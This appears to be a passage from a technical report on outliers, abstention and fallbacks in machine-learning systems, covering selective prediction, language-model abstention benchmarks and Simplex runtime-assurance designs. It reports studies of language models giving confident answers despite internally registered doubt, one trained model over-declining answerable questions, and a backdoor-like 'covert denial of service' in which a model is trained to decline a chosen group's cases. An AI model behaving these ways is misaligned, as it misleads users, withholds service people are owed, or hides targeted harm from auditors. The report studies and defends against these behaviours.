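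Small detection errors did little harm in the simulations, which used 15 fields, corrupted 10% of the values, and aimed for 90% coverage. At the strictest setting, the detector found 98.7% of corrupted values, and 3.5% of its flags were false. At the loosest, it found all of them, but 79.3% of its flags were false. Coverage stayed between 89.5% and 90.9% for both methods. Most of the tests used a detector that compares fields with one another, which violates the first assumption, so the 80% guarantee does not cover those results. Ordinary and weighted conformal prediction, by contrast, missed the target, and the weighted version gave infinitely wide intervals when 20% of values were corrupted.

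Peng and colleagues also reached 90% coverage on wing-noise measurements and on wind data from Brazil, where the two older methods again fell short. But they created most of the outliers by setting 2% of the values to 50 or 100. Values that extreme, such as a wing section 50 metres from front to back, are easy to detect, so real documents are probably harder. Coverage stayed above 90% in a third test, which added no artificial outliers and used gene data already known to contain some.

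### When the strange value is real

When a detector flags an amount of 120,000 euros, the invoice reader may have misread 1,200, or a customer may really have bought a machine for that price. Replacing the amount with the usual 1,200 fixes the error in the first case but introduces one in the second.

Repair methods generally assume the first case. *Cellwise and Casewise Robust Multivariate Regression with Inference* (2026) describes a method that moves suspicious values towards what the other fields predict. It assumes that the clean values of new cases follow the training distribution. Peng and colleagues assume that the answer depends on the value a field had before it was corrupted. If the 120,000 is genuine, payment may take 90 days because a director has to sign, but the forecast for the repaired invoice is 30 days, give or take 12. Even if the calibration set contains a few such purchases,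 the method's forecast ranges can miss the actual payment time for all of them and still reach 90% coverage, as could happen with the court summonses.

The repair also removes a warning sign. A payment of 120,000 would probably have made someone check the invoice, but the approval model now receives an ordinary 1,200. The company can preserve some of the warning by keeping the original value and marking the field as filled in. The proof in *Conformal Prediction with Missing Values* allows the model to use such marks, so they need not weaken the average guarantee for blank fields. In this case, the marks help only if the approval model or a person acts on them.

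## Declining to answer

A company that doesn't trust a repaired amount can withhold the answer. A selective predictor can do this because it combines a model that produces an answer for every input with a rule that decides whether to release it. Its main measures are the answer rate, the share of inputs it answers, and the error rate among those answers. (Papers on the subject usually call the answer rate "coverage", which is unrelated to the coverage of a conformal set.) Declining at random lowers the answer rate without changing the error rate, so a rule helps only if it withholds wrong answers more often than right ones.

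*Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) separates two reasons for declining. An input may be ambiguous, like a form that serves as both invoice and delivery note, or it may be novel, like the court summons. The paper also describes three ways to balance errors against unanswered inputs. The company can cap the error rate and answer as many inputs as possible, set a minimum answer rate and make as few errors as possible, or put a price on declining and minimise the total cost.

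### Chow's rule

Putting a price on declining goes back to C. K. Chow, who studied character recognition in the 1950s. His rule is to decline whenever even the best answer has a higher expected cost than declining. If an error costs 1 and declining costs c, this becomes:

answer if the highest probability is at least 1 − c

Suppose a misfiled document costs the company 20 euros and a clerk's check costs 2. Then c is 0.1, and the reader should answer only when it is at least 90% sure. If it gives "invoice" a probability of 0.70, answering has an expected cost of 6 euros, which is more than the cost of a check, so it should decline.

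The rule is optimal if the probabilities are the true ones, but those are hard to obtain, as Liang, Peng and Sun (2024) point out in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*. If the reader assigns a 0.97 probability that the summons is a reminder, the expected cost is 60 cents and the rule releases the answer, but the real cost is 20 euros. Corrupted inputs can cause the same problem. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) reports that a confidence threshold can work smoothly and still fail to track what the model has evidence for when some of the evidence is lost.

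### A threshold with a guaranteed error rate

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, gave a procedure that needs only a confidence score, not true probabilities. If the score is poor, the classifier declines to answer more often, but the guarantee on its error rate still holds.

1. Sort m labelled cases, kept out of the model's training, by confidence.
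2. Try a threshold in the middle of the list. Count the n cases at or above it and the k errors among them.
3. Find the error rate b at which k or fewer errors in n cases would have a probability of only δ/⌈log₂ m⌉. Here δ is the permitted chance that the guarantee fails, and ⌈log₂ m⌉ is the number of thresholds the search will try.
4. If b is below the target, lower the threshold so that the system answers more. Otherwise raise it. Then repeat from step 2.

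With 5,000 labelled documents, a target error rate of 1.5% and δ = 0.001, the search tries 13 thresholds. If 4,000 documents lie above a threshold, it passes only if they contain about 32 errors or fewer, an observed error rate of about 0.8% at most. A threshold with no errors above it needs at least 627 documents above it to pass.

The proof uses the fact that, for a given threshold, the labelled cases above it are a random sample of the inputs the system would answer. The number of errors therefore follows a binomial distribution, and the 13 chances of failure add up to at most δ. The proof has a small gap because it treats each threshold as fixed in advance, while the search picks later thresholds based on earlier results. Dividing δ by all 5,000 possible thresholds would close the gap, but would raise the 627 documents to 1,021.

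Geifman and El-Yaniv tried the procedure on three collections of images with δ = 0.001. The error on fresh test images stayed within the guaranteed limit every time. These are the answer rates:

| Target error rate | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | ImageNet (1,000 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 84.7% | 21.3% | 25.9% |
| 5% | 96.0% | 44.5% | 48.8% |
| 10% | not needed | 59.5% | 65.0% |
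| 20% | not needed | 77.8% | 86.8% |

Today's networks would answer far more often, but strict error limits would probably still cut their answer rate the most. On CIFAR-100, lowering the limit from 5% to 2% halved the answer rate.

The guarantee assumes that the labelled cases are independent draws from the same distribution as later inputs. An outlier breaks this assumption, and declining can even make matters worse. Suppose that at the company's threshold the reader answers 80% of ordinary documents, with an error rate of 1.5%. Then summonses start to arrive, make up 2% of documents, and all get confident wrong answers. Out of 10,000 documents, the reader answers 7,840 ordinary ones with about 118 errors and 200 summonses with 200 errors, so 3.95% of its answers are wrong. Because the reader declines a fifth of the ordinary documents and none of the summonses, summonses rise from 2% of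 documents to about 2.5% of answers.

### Declining with the help of a detector

The company could instead decline whatever an outlier detector flags. Let a be the detector's false-alarm rate, m its miss rate and p, as before, the share of outliers. Then:

error among answers = [(1 − p)(1 − a) × (error on ordinary inputs) + p × m × (error on outliers)] / [(1 − p)(1 − a) + p × m]

As before, the reader errs on 1% of ordinary documents and 50% of outliers, and 2% of documents are outliers. Suppose the detector flags 80% of outliers and 5% of ordinary documents, and the reader declines to answer on those it flags. Out of 10,000 documents, the reader answers 9,310 ordinary ones with 93 errors and 40 outliers with 20 errors. The error rate among answers is 1.21%, down from 1.98% when the reader answered every document, and now within the 1.5% limit. The reader declines 650 documents, or 6.5%.

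| Share of outliers | Error if it answers everything | Error among answers | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.98% | 1.21% | 6.5% |
| 5% | 3.45% | 1.54% | 8.8% |
| 10% | 5.90% | 2.12% | 12.5% |
| 20% | 10.80% | 3.45% | 20.0% |

The limit fails once outliers exceed about 4.7% of documents, compared with about 1.02% without the detector. Declining to answer therefore lets the limit tolerate many more outliers, but it still depends on p.

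All of this assumes that flagging and error are independent within each group, so that the detector is as likely to flag a correctly read outlier as a misread one. That is doubtful, because a summons that resembles a reminder tends to get both a low outlier score and a confident wrong answer. The outliers that the detector misses are therefore probably misread more often than outliers in general. Blurred invoices have the opposite effect, since the detector flags many of the ones that the reader gets wrong. In the worst case, the reader misreads all 40 missed outliers and the detector flags none of the 98 misread ordinary documents. The error rate among answers is then 1.48%, just inside the limit, but it would exceed the limit if outliers made up more than 2.1% of documents. An engineer who can't check the assumption therefore has hardly any margin.

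The reader would have got about 565 of the 650 declined documents right, so the company gives up those correct answers to prevent 85 errors. By Chow's reasoning, this is worthwhile if declining a document costs less than about 13% of what an error costs.

### The distance from a perfect rule

A perfect rule would decline only wrong answers, so it could bring the reader's error rate from 1.98% to below 1.5% by declining 49 documents instead of 650. In the doctoral thesis *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, Rabanser (2025) divides the gap between a real rule and a perfect one into five parts: noise in the answers themselves, a model too limited for the task, a confidence score that ranks inputs in the wrong order, chance variation from finite samples, and a remainder. He argues that simple recalibration, which adjusts a model's probabilities after training, can't correct the ranking.

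Liang and colleagues show that rescaling a network's logits can change the order in which documents are declined. Suppose the reader gives one document the logits 10, 9, 0 and 0, and another 10, 8.5, 8.5 and 8.5. The top probabilities are 73% and 60%, so a rule based on them would decline the second document first. If all the logits were four times as large, the answers would stay the same, but the top probabilities would be 98.2% and 99.3%, and the rule would decline the first document first. Liang and colleagues therefore base their scores on margins between logits. The gap between the top two is 1 in the first document and 1.5 in the second, and rescaling doesn't change which gap is larger. Because recalibration often involves rescaling, it can also change the order of top probabilities, but nothing ensures that the new order is better.

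They wanted one rule to handle three sources of error: ordinary inputs, inputs of new classes, and altered inputs of known classes. They report that margin scores did this more reliably than scores built on probabilities. In a footnote, however, they assume that inputs following no statistical pattern have already been found and removed. The error rate among answers is undefined unless new inputs follow a stable distribution, so their framework applies to summonses that arrive regularly but not to a one-off bizarre document.

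Rabanser also warns that someone who controls the model can train it to report low confidence for a chosen group of people, so that the system keeps declining their cases while its overall accuracy stays high. He calls this covert denial of service and says that standard tests rarely reveal it. His defence combines checks of the model's calibration with cryptographic proof that the operator ran the model that the auditors checked.

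### Limits that hold for arbitrary inputs

In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) proved an error limit that holds for any new inputs, even ones chosen by an adversary who knows the model. They consider yes-or-no questions, such as whether a document is an invoice. The right answers must follow a fixed rule from a known family of rules, and the training labels must be correct.

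Such a limit is impossible if the system must always answer, because a document unlike every training example could be either. Being allowed to decline isn't enough either. An adversary who finds one invoice that the model misreads can send it 10,000 times, and no single copy looks suspicious. The system therefore has to see the new documents together before it decides which to answer, although it doesn't need their labels. The algorithm, called Rejectron, works like this:

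1. Train a classifier on the labelled documents.
2. Search the family for another rule that agrees with the classifier on every training document but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the new ones. Count only new documents that the system has not yet declined.
3. Decline every document on which the two disagree, and search again.
4. Stop when the search finds no such rule.

The proof uses the fact that the true rule belongs to the family and agrees with the classifier on every training document. If the classifier were wrong on more than a share ε of the new documents, the search could therefore have picked the true rule and would not have stopped. The algorithm is fairly unlikely to decline ordinary new documents, because they resemble the training documents, which it never declines.

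With n labelled and n new documents, the share of errors and the share of ordinary documents declined are each at most

√((2d/n) × log₂ 2n) + (1/n) × log₂(1/δ)

Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that rules in the family can label in every possible way. For rules of the form "the amount lies between two limits", d is 2. With 10,000 documents of each kind and 99% confidence, the bound is 7.6%, and lowering it to 1.5% takes about 350,000 of each. For the rules a large neural network can represent, d is very large, so the formula gives no useful bound for a modern document reader. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better in general.

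The number of declined answers can grow without a fixed ceiling. The share declined among new inputs is at most the share declined among ordinary inputs plus the total variation distance between the old and new distributions. For the switch from scanners to phones, that distance is 0.31, so the system might decline nearly a third of documents on top of its usual share. If the new inputs have nothing in common with the old ones, the system may decline all of them.

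The error limit is still an average over the batch, so it can hold even if the system misreads every summons. The limit also counts errors as a share of all new documents, including those the system declines. If the system declines half of them, an error rate of 1.5% over the whole batch means that 3% of its answers are wrong.

In a small experiment, Goldwasser and colleagues trained a classifier on lower-case handwritten letters and then tested it on a mix of lower-case letters and capitals. A simple version of their method that ignores labels declined to classify some letters, mostly capitals, and was highly accurate on the rest.

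Kalai and Kanade, in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021), return to Chow's fixed price for declining. Their method considers every rule that fits the training data, asks how costly the released answers would be if the worst of those rules were the true one, and chooses what to decline so that this worst case is as cheap as possible. If an error costs 1 and declining costs c, the expected cost per document is at most

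c × (total variation distance) + (2d/n) × log₂ 3n

For the switch to phones, with c = 0.1, d = 2 and n = 10,000, this is 0.031 + 0.006, equivalent to 3.7 errors per hundred documents. Without a shift, only the 0.006 (0.6%) remains, far below the earlier bound of 7.6%. Kalai and Kanade can improve on that bound because they limit a single combined total for errors and refusals, while Goldwasser and colleagues separately limit errors on new inputs and refusals of ordinary ones.

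A company that has to answer documents as they arrive can't easily wait for a batch. Kalai and Kanade suggest replacing one document in an earlier unlabelled batch with each new document and running the method again. The guarantee then holds only if the new document comes from the same distribution as that batch, so a batch collected before summonses began to arrive gives no guarantee about the first summons.

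Conservative classifiers, an idea from AI alignment research, replace the batch with a forecast of the next input. Let t(x) be the probability of input x in the training data and q(x) its probability in the forecast. The engineer knows the model's average error on the training data but not which inputs cause it, and so has to fear that the errors sit on inputs that will be much more common in future. The rule is to answer x with probability

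min(1, k × t(x)/q(x))

and to choose the constant k so that the worst-case cost of errors and declined answers together is as low as possible.

Photographs were 2% of the old documents. If the reader's 1% error rate came entirely from them, it misread half of all photographs. Once photographs make up a third of documents, answering everything could give an error rate of 16.7%. If declining is again counted as 0.1 of an error, the best rule answers every scan and about 4% of photographs. In the worst case, its errors and declined documents together count as 3.9 errors per hundred documents. The rule never answers a summons, because t(x) is zero for a summons.

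That protection depends on knowing t(x) and q(x) for whole scanned pages, and estimating their ratio is the same problem that made reweighting a calibration set hard. It also depends on the forecast. If the company expects the old mix of documents to continue, the ratio is 1 everywhere, the rule answers everything, and the 16.7% is possible again.

Later work varies what the system sees and what it may refuse. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) describes a line of research in which the learner may reject the entire new distribution instead of single inputs. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) studies inputs that arrive one at a time while an adversary inserts some of its own, and counts declining an input as a mistake if the adversary did not insert it.

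Fresh labels make the problem much easier. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) obtains the right answers for a random sample from a recent window of inputs, then computes an upper bound on the error rate among the answers released in that window. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) aims to keep that rate below a target through a series of shifts, given a labelled batch after each. Both methods can react to summonses once some appear in a labelled sample.

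### Language models that can say "I don't know"

A language model can decline in words, without a separate rule or threshold. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 20 models did this on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions had no known answer, some rested on a false premise, and others lacked necessary information. For instance, the researchers stripped school mathematics problems of everything before the final question.

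In *AbstentionBench*, the share of unanswerable questions that a model declined ranged from almost all to almost none, depending on the dataset. Within the Llama family, going from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters made hardly any difference. Training for step-by-step reasoning lowered the share by 24% on average, but that figure compares only two reasoning models with the models they came from. Another language model decided what counted as declining, and it agreed with human judges 88% of the time. The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their reasoning text, then gave a definite answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but fail to act on it. In *AbstentionBench*, instructions describing when to decline helped, without causing many more needless refusals.

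The models in that study are old, but newer ones still have the problem. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) gave six leading models 6,069 instructions for a robot, each with a picture. The models declined 41.3% of instructions about an object that wasn't in the picture and only 2.6% of those that could refer to several objects. Within the GPT 5.4 family, models again declined less often with more reasoning effort.

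The experiment in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to the court summons example, in which all four document types are wrong. The team wrote 194 multiple-choice questions based on Arctic research, each with an option to decline, and gave eight recent models two versions of every question. One version included the right answer, and the other replaced it with a wrong one. When the right answer was included, decline rates ranged from 0.0% (ChatGPT 5.6 Terra) to 63.0% (ChatGPT Astra). Replacing it raised the rate by only 5.05 percentage points on average. The increase was statistically significant for just two models, Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, at about 11 points each.

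Astra's 63% probably includes some justified refusals. The models had to answer from memory, and someone who doesn't know the answer is right to decline even if it is among the options. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) similarly criticizes *AbstentionBench* for not separating questions that nobody could answer from questions that are too hard for the model. The published figures imply that Astra was right about nine times in ten when it answered a question that had a right option. When no option was right, it still picked one about 26% of the time. The share of its answers that are wrong therefore depends heavily on the mix of questions, much like the document reader's. It is roughly 8% if every question has a right option and 46% if half of them have none.

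Declining more questions reduces wrong answers. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each correctly described 38.8% of the things they were asked about. Llama declined 31.2% of the questions and got 30.0% wrong, while Gemma declined 2.5% and got 58.7% wrong. Other models left many questions unanswered, and GPT-5 Mini declined almost half.

Researchers disagree about whether training can improve the trade-off between avoiding errors and answering questions, or only shift the balance. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested three models trained to decline better and found that none clearly beat what other models already achieved at a similar answer rate. For one of them, Trust-Align 7B, accuracy fell from 57.9% to 24.5%, largely because it declined questions that other models answered correctly. *KARL* (2026) got a better result by rewarding a model according to what it knows. On a set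 of questions from web searches, Llama 3.1 gave 38.6% fewer wrong answers and its accuracy rose by 4.0%. The two findings are compatible because *KARL* compares a model with the same model before that training, which may have been well short of the best available trade-off, whereas *DeclineCraft* compares models with the best of the others.

Models may guess instead of declining partly because of how developers score them. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that four widely used tests give no credit for declining. On a question with four options, a blind guess scores 0.25 points on average and declining scores nothing, so a model trained towards such scores learns to guess. Chow's rule suggests penalizing wrong answers. If a right answer scores one point, a wrong one loses nine and declining scores zero, answering beats declining on average only when the model is more than 90%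 confident.

A company can measure how its document reader behaves before real outliers arrive. *PhantomBench* (2026) asks models about concepts that don't exist and reports that their behaviour on these reliably predicts their behaviour on rare real concepts. Invented document types might serve the same purpose, although nobody seems to have checked whether the result carries over from concepts to scanned pages.

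## Fallback: what the system does instead of answering

A fallback is what happens when a system declines to answer, such as a stop, a switch to a simpler controller or a human decision. It is needed because a document may still need processing or a car may still be moving. Fallbacks also make mistakes and take time, so an error limit for the whole system has to include them.

### When each fallback is safe

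Stopping suits the document reader fairly well because most invoices can wait a day, though a court summons with a deadline may not be able to. In general, a stop is safe only if the system can stop without causing harm and can remain stopped. A car that stops in a motorway lane can cause a crash, and an aircraft in flight can't stop. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of a system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground, which uses a predefined roll and pull as its fallback.

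Fallback stops have caused harm in practice. In San Francisco in October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. The taxi stopped, then dragged her about six metres as it tried to pull over, which was its programmed response to a collision.

Even when stopping is a safe fallback, it takes distance. A car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) that brakes at 6 m/s² needs 20²/(2 × 6) = 33 metres to stop. If the decision to brake comes one second late, the car travels another 20 metres first and needs 53 metres in total. With an obstacle 50 metres ahead, the car stops 17 metres short if it brakes immediately, but hits the obstacle at about 6 m/s if it brakes one second late.

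Slowing down early shortens both the distance the car travels during the delay and the distance it needs to brake. At 10 m/s, it needs 18 metres in total to stop. But slowing down only gains time, and something else has to resolve the problem. A person could do so, but if they need ten seconds to take over, a car at 20 m/s travels 200 metres in that time. Asking a human is therefore safe only if the situation stays safe until they respond.

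| Fallback | Safe when | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The system can reach the stopped state and remain there safely | A motorway lane, an aircraft in flight |
| Slow down | The time gained is enough to resolve the problem | An obstacle that the car can't detect at any distance |
| Simpler verified controller | It can recover from the current state, and its inputs are sound | Ice, if the proof assumed a dry road |
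| Human decision | The situation can wait, and the person does better than the model | A driver with two seconds to react |

### The Simplex design

Engineers have a standard way of moving control from a learned controller to a simpler one. In the Simplex design, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered, a monitor watches a high-performance controller that nobody has verified, and a verified safe controller stands ready. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the switching rule as a formula, which amounts to this:

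- If the learned controller's action would lead to a state in the safe set, carry it out.
- Otherwise, carry out the safe controller's action.

The safe set contains states from which the safe controller can still keep the system out of danger. For the car, it might contain every combination of speed and distance at which the car can still brake in time.

The monitor doesn't have to recognise outliers. An unfamiliar image may cause the learned controller to command full throttle towards a wall, but the monitor only has to check where that action would lead. This gives a worst-case guarantee that covers any mistake by the learned controller, without the need to verify a large neural network, which current methods can't do.

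The safe controller can be small because it only has to maintain or restore safety, not match what the learned controller can do. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this asymmetry fundamental to Simplex. Similarly, the rule that blocks payments above 5,000 euros without a person's approval limits the loss from any misread invoice, even though the rule doesn't process invoices itself.

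Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built a working example with a pendulum that a motor balances upright. A small neural network normally controls it, and the safe controller is a simple formula that pushes harder the further the pendulum is from its target. The researchers described the pendulum's angles and speeds by a vector x and estimated the recoverable states as those for which

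xᵀPx < 1

where P is a matrix that they chose to make this region as large as possible. The value is near 0 when the pendulum is close to balance and near 1 when recovery is becoming doubtful. The monitor switches to the safe controller when the value reaches 1, and back to the network only when it falls below 0.1. The gap stops the system from flipping rapidly between the two. In one demonstration, a push drove the pendulum towards instability under the network, and the safe controller brought it back.

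### The conditions behind the guarantee

The guarantee holds only if the system switches to the fallback in time, the fallback is safe when started from any state in which it may take over, and the fallback's inputs are sound.

Timing was tight even for the pendulum. The controller needed a new command every 4 milliseconds, and the full path through the neural network took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds in 10,000 measurements. The monitor, whose value took less than half a microsecond to compute, therefore also checks whether the network's commands are arriving on time, and can switch if they aren't. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes designs that apply a similar rule to the safety check. They verify proposed commands while the system runs, and use a stored safe sequence if the verification takes too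 long.

Nesti and colleagues left out one step of the rule: their monitor checks the present state but not the state that the next command would produce, so a single bad command could in principle push the pendulum beyond recovery. They acknowledge this and report that it never happened in their experiments, probably because they estimated the recoverable region cautiously. The estimate also rests on simulation. When they varied the model's parameters by 5%, the safe controller recovered from every state they sampled inside the boundary, but they note that sampling can't give an absolute guarantee.

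*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) states the conditions formally for a car. Every action that passes the check must be safe, and in every permitted state the safety layer must have a safe action that leads to another permitted state. The theorem follows quickly, because the car only carries out actions that have passed the check or come from the safety layer. But the check has to cover the next state as well as the next movement. If a car travelling at 20 m/s is 34 metres from a wall, driving on for another tenth of a second causes no collision, but it leaves the car 32 metres away when it needs 33.

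Their safety layer builds on an earlier design called Perception Simplex. It uses a laser scanner (lidar) and a classical algorithm that provably detects an obstacle of height y at distance x if

y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the scanner and the algorithm. Take invented values of k = 0.02 and b = 0.1 metres. The algorithm is then sure to detect an obstacle 1.2 metres high from 55 metres away, which is just enough for the 53 metres that the car needs at 20 m/s. It is sure to detect one 0.7 metres high only from 30 metres, so with the same one-second delay the car may drive at no more than 13.9 m/s (50 km/h). A proof about perception thus becomes a speed limit.

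The speed limit works only if its assumptions hold. If ice halves the braking deceleration to 3 m/s², stopping from 20 m/s takes 67 metres, not counting any delay. Bansal and colleagues also assume that obstacles stand still and that no sensor fails. An outlier, such as heavy snow that blocks the laser scanner, can therefore make the verified fallback fail as well as the learned controller.

Some designs don't need a fallback verified in advance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* describes a system that keeps simulating what the fallback would do and can return at any time to the latest plan that was safe. The guarantee then depends on the simulation matching the real world.

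### What a fallback may take from the learned system

Perception Simplex brakes to a full stop for any critical obstacle that the learned system missed, even if the obstacle is in the next lane. Bansal and colleagues reduce such stops in two ways. Before overriding an unsafe action, the safety layer sends its constraints to the learned system, which then proposes another action. The safety layer also uses the learned system's lane boundaries to brake only for obstacles in the car's own lane.

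Safety standards normally forbid the second step, because a fault in the learned system could then reach the fallback. Bansal and colleagues allow it only for information that is independent of the function the fallback protects. Obstacle detection and lane detection meet this condition if neither uses the other's output. The condition rules out using a stage that prepares data for the learned obstacle detector, because a fault there could make both the detector and the fallback miss the obstacle.

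In the paper's model, a fault passes along each connection with some probability. If that probability is 0.5 for every connection, and lane detection and obstacle detection both fail, the chance that the planner goes wrong is 75% with no safety layer, 50% with Perception Simplex, and 62.5% if the safety layer also uses the lane boundaries. Bansal and colleagues correctly treat double failures as outside the guarantee of either design. But lane and obstacle detection usually work from the same sensors, so an unfamiliar scene could well confuse both, and the 12.5 points added by using the lane boundaries would then matter.

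The document company faces the same choice, since a clerk who reviews the reader's typed text instead of the scan will inherit its errors.

### Predicting danger under unfamiliar conditions

If engineers can't describe the recoverable states in advance, the monitor can try to predict danger. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, make the same point as Guérin and colleagues, that an unfamiliar input need not cause a failure. They trained a small network to balance a pole on a cart, then changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass. Many of the movements were very unlike those in training, but the network often kept the pole upright.

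Their monitor works as follows.

1. A neural network predicts the car's next five positions from the last five.
2. The monitor finds the smallest predicted distance to any obstacle and subtracts the required clearance. If the smallest distance is 0.5 metres and the clearance is 0.3, the safety margin is 0.2.
3. The adaptive method of Gibbs and Candès supplies an allowance for prediction error, which grows after the prediction has proved too optimistic.
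4. The monitor raises an alarm if the margin is smaller than the allowance. An allowance of 0.25 would trigger one here.

The researchers also save the cases that the network predicted badly and train additional networks on them. The monitor then uses whichever network best fits the current movements.

They tested this on two simulated cars. One drove through a narrow hallway with missing or noisy laser readings, and the other raced against up to five cars after training against only one. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of safety violations that the monitor predicted, and the second is the share of its alarms that were correct.

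| Condition | Prediction alone | With the allowance | With allowance and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five laser readings missing | 48% / 100% | 56% / 92% | 94% / 76% |
| Strong noise in the readings | 79% / 97% | 96% / 61% | 98% / 79% |
| Up to five other cars | 82% / 71% | 97% / 54% | 98% / 59% |

With retraining, alarms came on average 4.8 to 4.9 steps before a violation, out of a possible five. This result is impressive, but the networks had already trained on the same kind of fault. The figure that applies to the first car to lose five laser readings, before any such training, is 56%.

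The tests also favoured the monitor by giving it the true positions of the car and all obstacles, so the missing readings affected only the controller. A real monitor would probably share some of the damaged sensors. The monitor only raised alarms and wasn't connected to a fallback, so the results don't show whether five steps would be enough to avoid a crash. If every alarm among the five other cars led to a stop, about two stops in five would be needless.

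The proven limit is much weaker than the measured results because the adaptive method guarantees only a long-run average. With the paper's settings, it guarantees a large enough allowance in only 79.5% of 200 steps, and all the failures could occur at sharp corners, where the allowance matters most.

### Counting the reviewers' errors

The document company has more time than a car, so it can give declined documents to clerks. In the running example, the reader answers 9,350 of 10,000 documents with 113 errors and declines the other 650. The total error rate then depends on the clerks:

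total error = (113 + 650 × reviewers' error rate) / 10,000

| Reviewers' error rate on declined documents | Their errors | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1.13% |
| 5% | 32.5 | 1.46% |
| 10% | 65 | 1.78% |
| 13% | 85 | 1.98% |

The limit of 1.5% holds at 5% and fails at 10%. The break-even point is about 5.7%.

The last row describes clerks who accept whatever the reader would have answered. The reader would have misread 85 of the 650, so the total returns to the 1.98% that the company had without declining anything, and the company would be paying for reviews that change nothing. Hiding the reader's suggestion until the clerk has decided would prevent this but make each review slower.

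The company also has to test the clerks on the same mix of documents that the system declines. The 650 declined documents consist of 490 ordinary ones and 160 outliers. If clerks err on 1% of the ordinary documents and 20% of the outliers, they make about 37 errors, which brings the total error rate to almost exactly 1.5%. A test on ordinary documents alone would show a clerk error rate of 1% and suggest plenty of room under the error limit. The clerks' error rate may also rise with the number of declined documents, since they would presumably do worse when tired and facing a growing pile.

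### Avoiding catastrophe by asking for help

A system that learns from the clerks' answers should need them less over time. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) ask whether it can get there without making a disastrous mistake on the way. Most learning theory assumes that a system can recover from any error, and so lets it try everything. Plaut and colleagues instead multiply together the chances of getting through each round without an irreparable error. A 99.99% chance per round gives only a 37% chance over 10,000 rounds, so the total risk has to be small, not just the average risk per round.

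In their model, the system sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The system never observes how risky an action was. The theory makes these assumptions:

- The mentor always answers and follows a fixed policy. The bound limits only the risk that the system adds to the mentor's own.
- An action that the mentor chose for one input is nearly as safe for a similar one. If the inputs are a distance r apart, the difference in risk is at most L × r, for some constant L.
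- The mentor's policy belongs to a known family that is simple enough to learn. The family may have a finite VC dimension, provided that the inputs don't concentrate too much in any small region, or meet a stricter condition that allows arbitrary inputs.
- The system can measure how far a new input is from earlier ones.

The algorithm queries the mentor on some inputs at random to learn the mentor's policy. For every other input, it chooses a proposed action and finds the nearest earlier input on which the mentor took that action. If the distance between the two inputs is above a threshold, it queries the mentor. Learning keeps mistakes rare, and the threshold limits the harm from each one, because the system acts alone only when the mentor took the same action on a similar input.

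*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) later gave a more general proof with different rates. For a million inputs, each described by a single number, its algorithm asks for help on about 32,000 of them at random and uses a distance threshold of 0.001. It makes about 32 mistakes, each adding at most 0.001 to the risk, for a total of at most about 0.03. It also asks roughly a thousand questions about unfamiliar inputs for each possible action. These figures leave out constants and logarithms.

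If n numbers describe each of T inputs, the bounds grow or shrink as follows, again without constants and logarithms:

| | 2024 result | 2025 result |
|---|---|---|
| Added risk | T^(−1/(2n+1)) | T^(−1/(2n+2)) |
| Number of questions | T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) |
| Questions in a million inputs, n = 1 | 100,000 | 32,000 |
| Questions in a million inputs, n = 2 | 251,000 | 100,000 |
| Questions in a million inputs, n = 10 | 720,000 | 534,000 |

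The share of inputs that need a question falls towards zero as T grows, but very slowly when n is large. With 100 numbers per document, even the 2025 formula gives 934,000 questions for a million inputs. The omitted factors matter too. The 2024 limit on questions includes a logarithm of about 14 here, which raises the limit from 100,000 to more than the total number of inputs. These results show that safe learning is possible in principle, but a company can't use them to plan how many clerks it needs.

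The assumption of a simple family is necessary. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that without some such restriction, a system that asks about a vanishing share of inputs is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. Suppose the inputs lie between 0 and 1, a range divided into 100,000 equal sections, and knowing which of two actions is safe in one section doesn't help in the others. After 10,000 questions, at least 90% of sections are still unexplored, and the system can only guess there. Each wrong guess adds a risk of just 1 in 400,000 on average. But over ten million inputs, the system makes about 4.5 million wrong guesses, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000, whereas the mentor would certainly have avoided it.

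The theory covers the first court summons if the summons is far from every earlier document by the system's own measure of distance. If it has the same features as a reminder, the system doesn't ask for help. The theory rules this case out by assuming that the same action can't be right for one input and badly wrong for another when the two are almost no distance apart. Whoever builds the system has to find a measure of distance that makes this assumption true.

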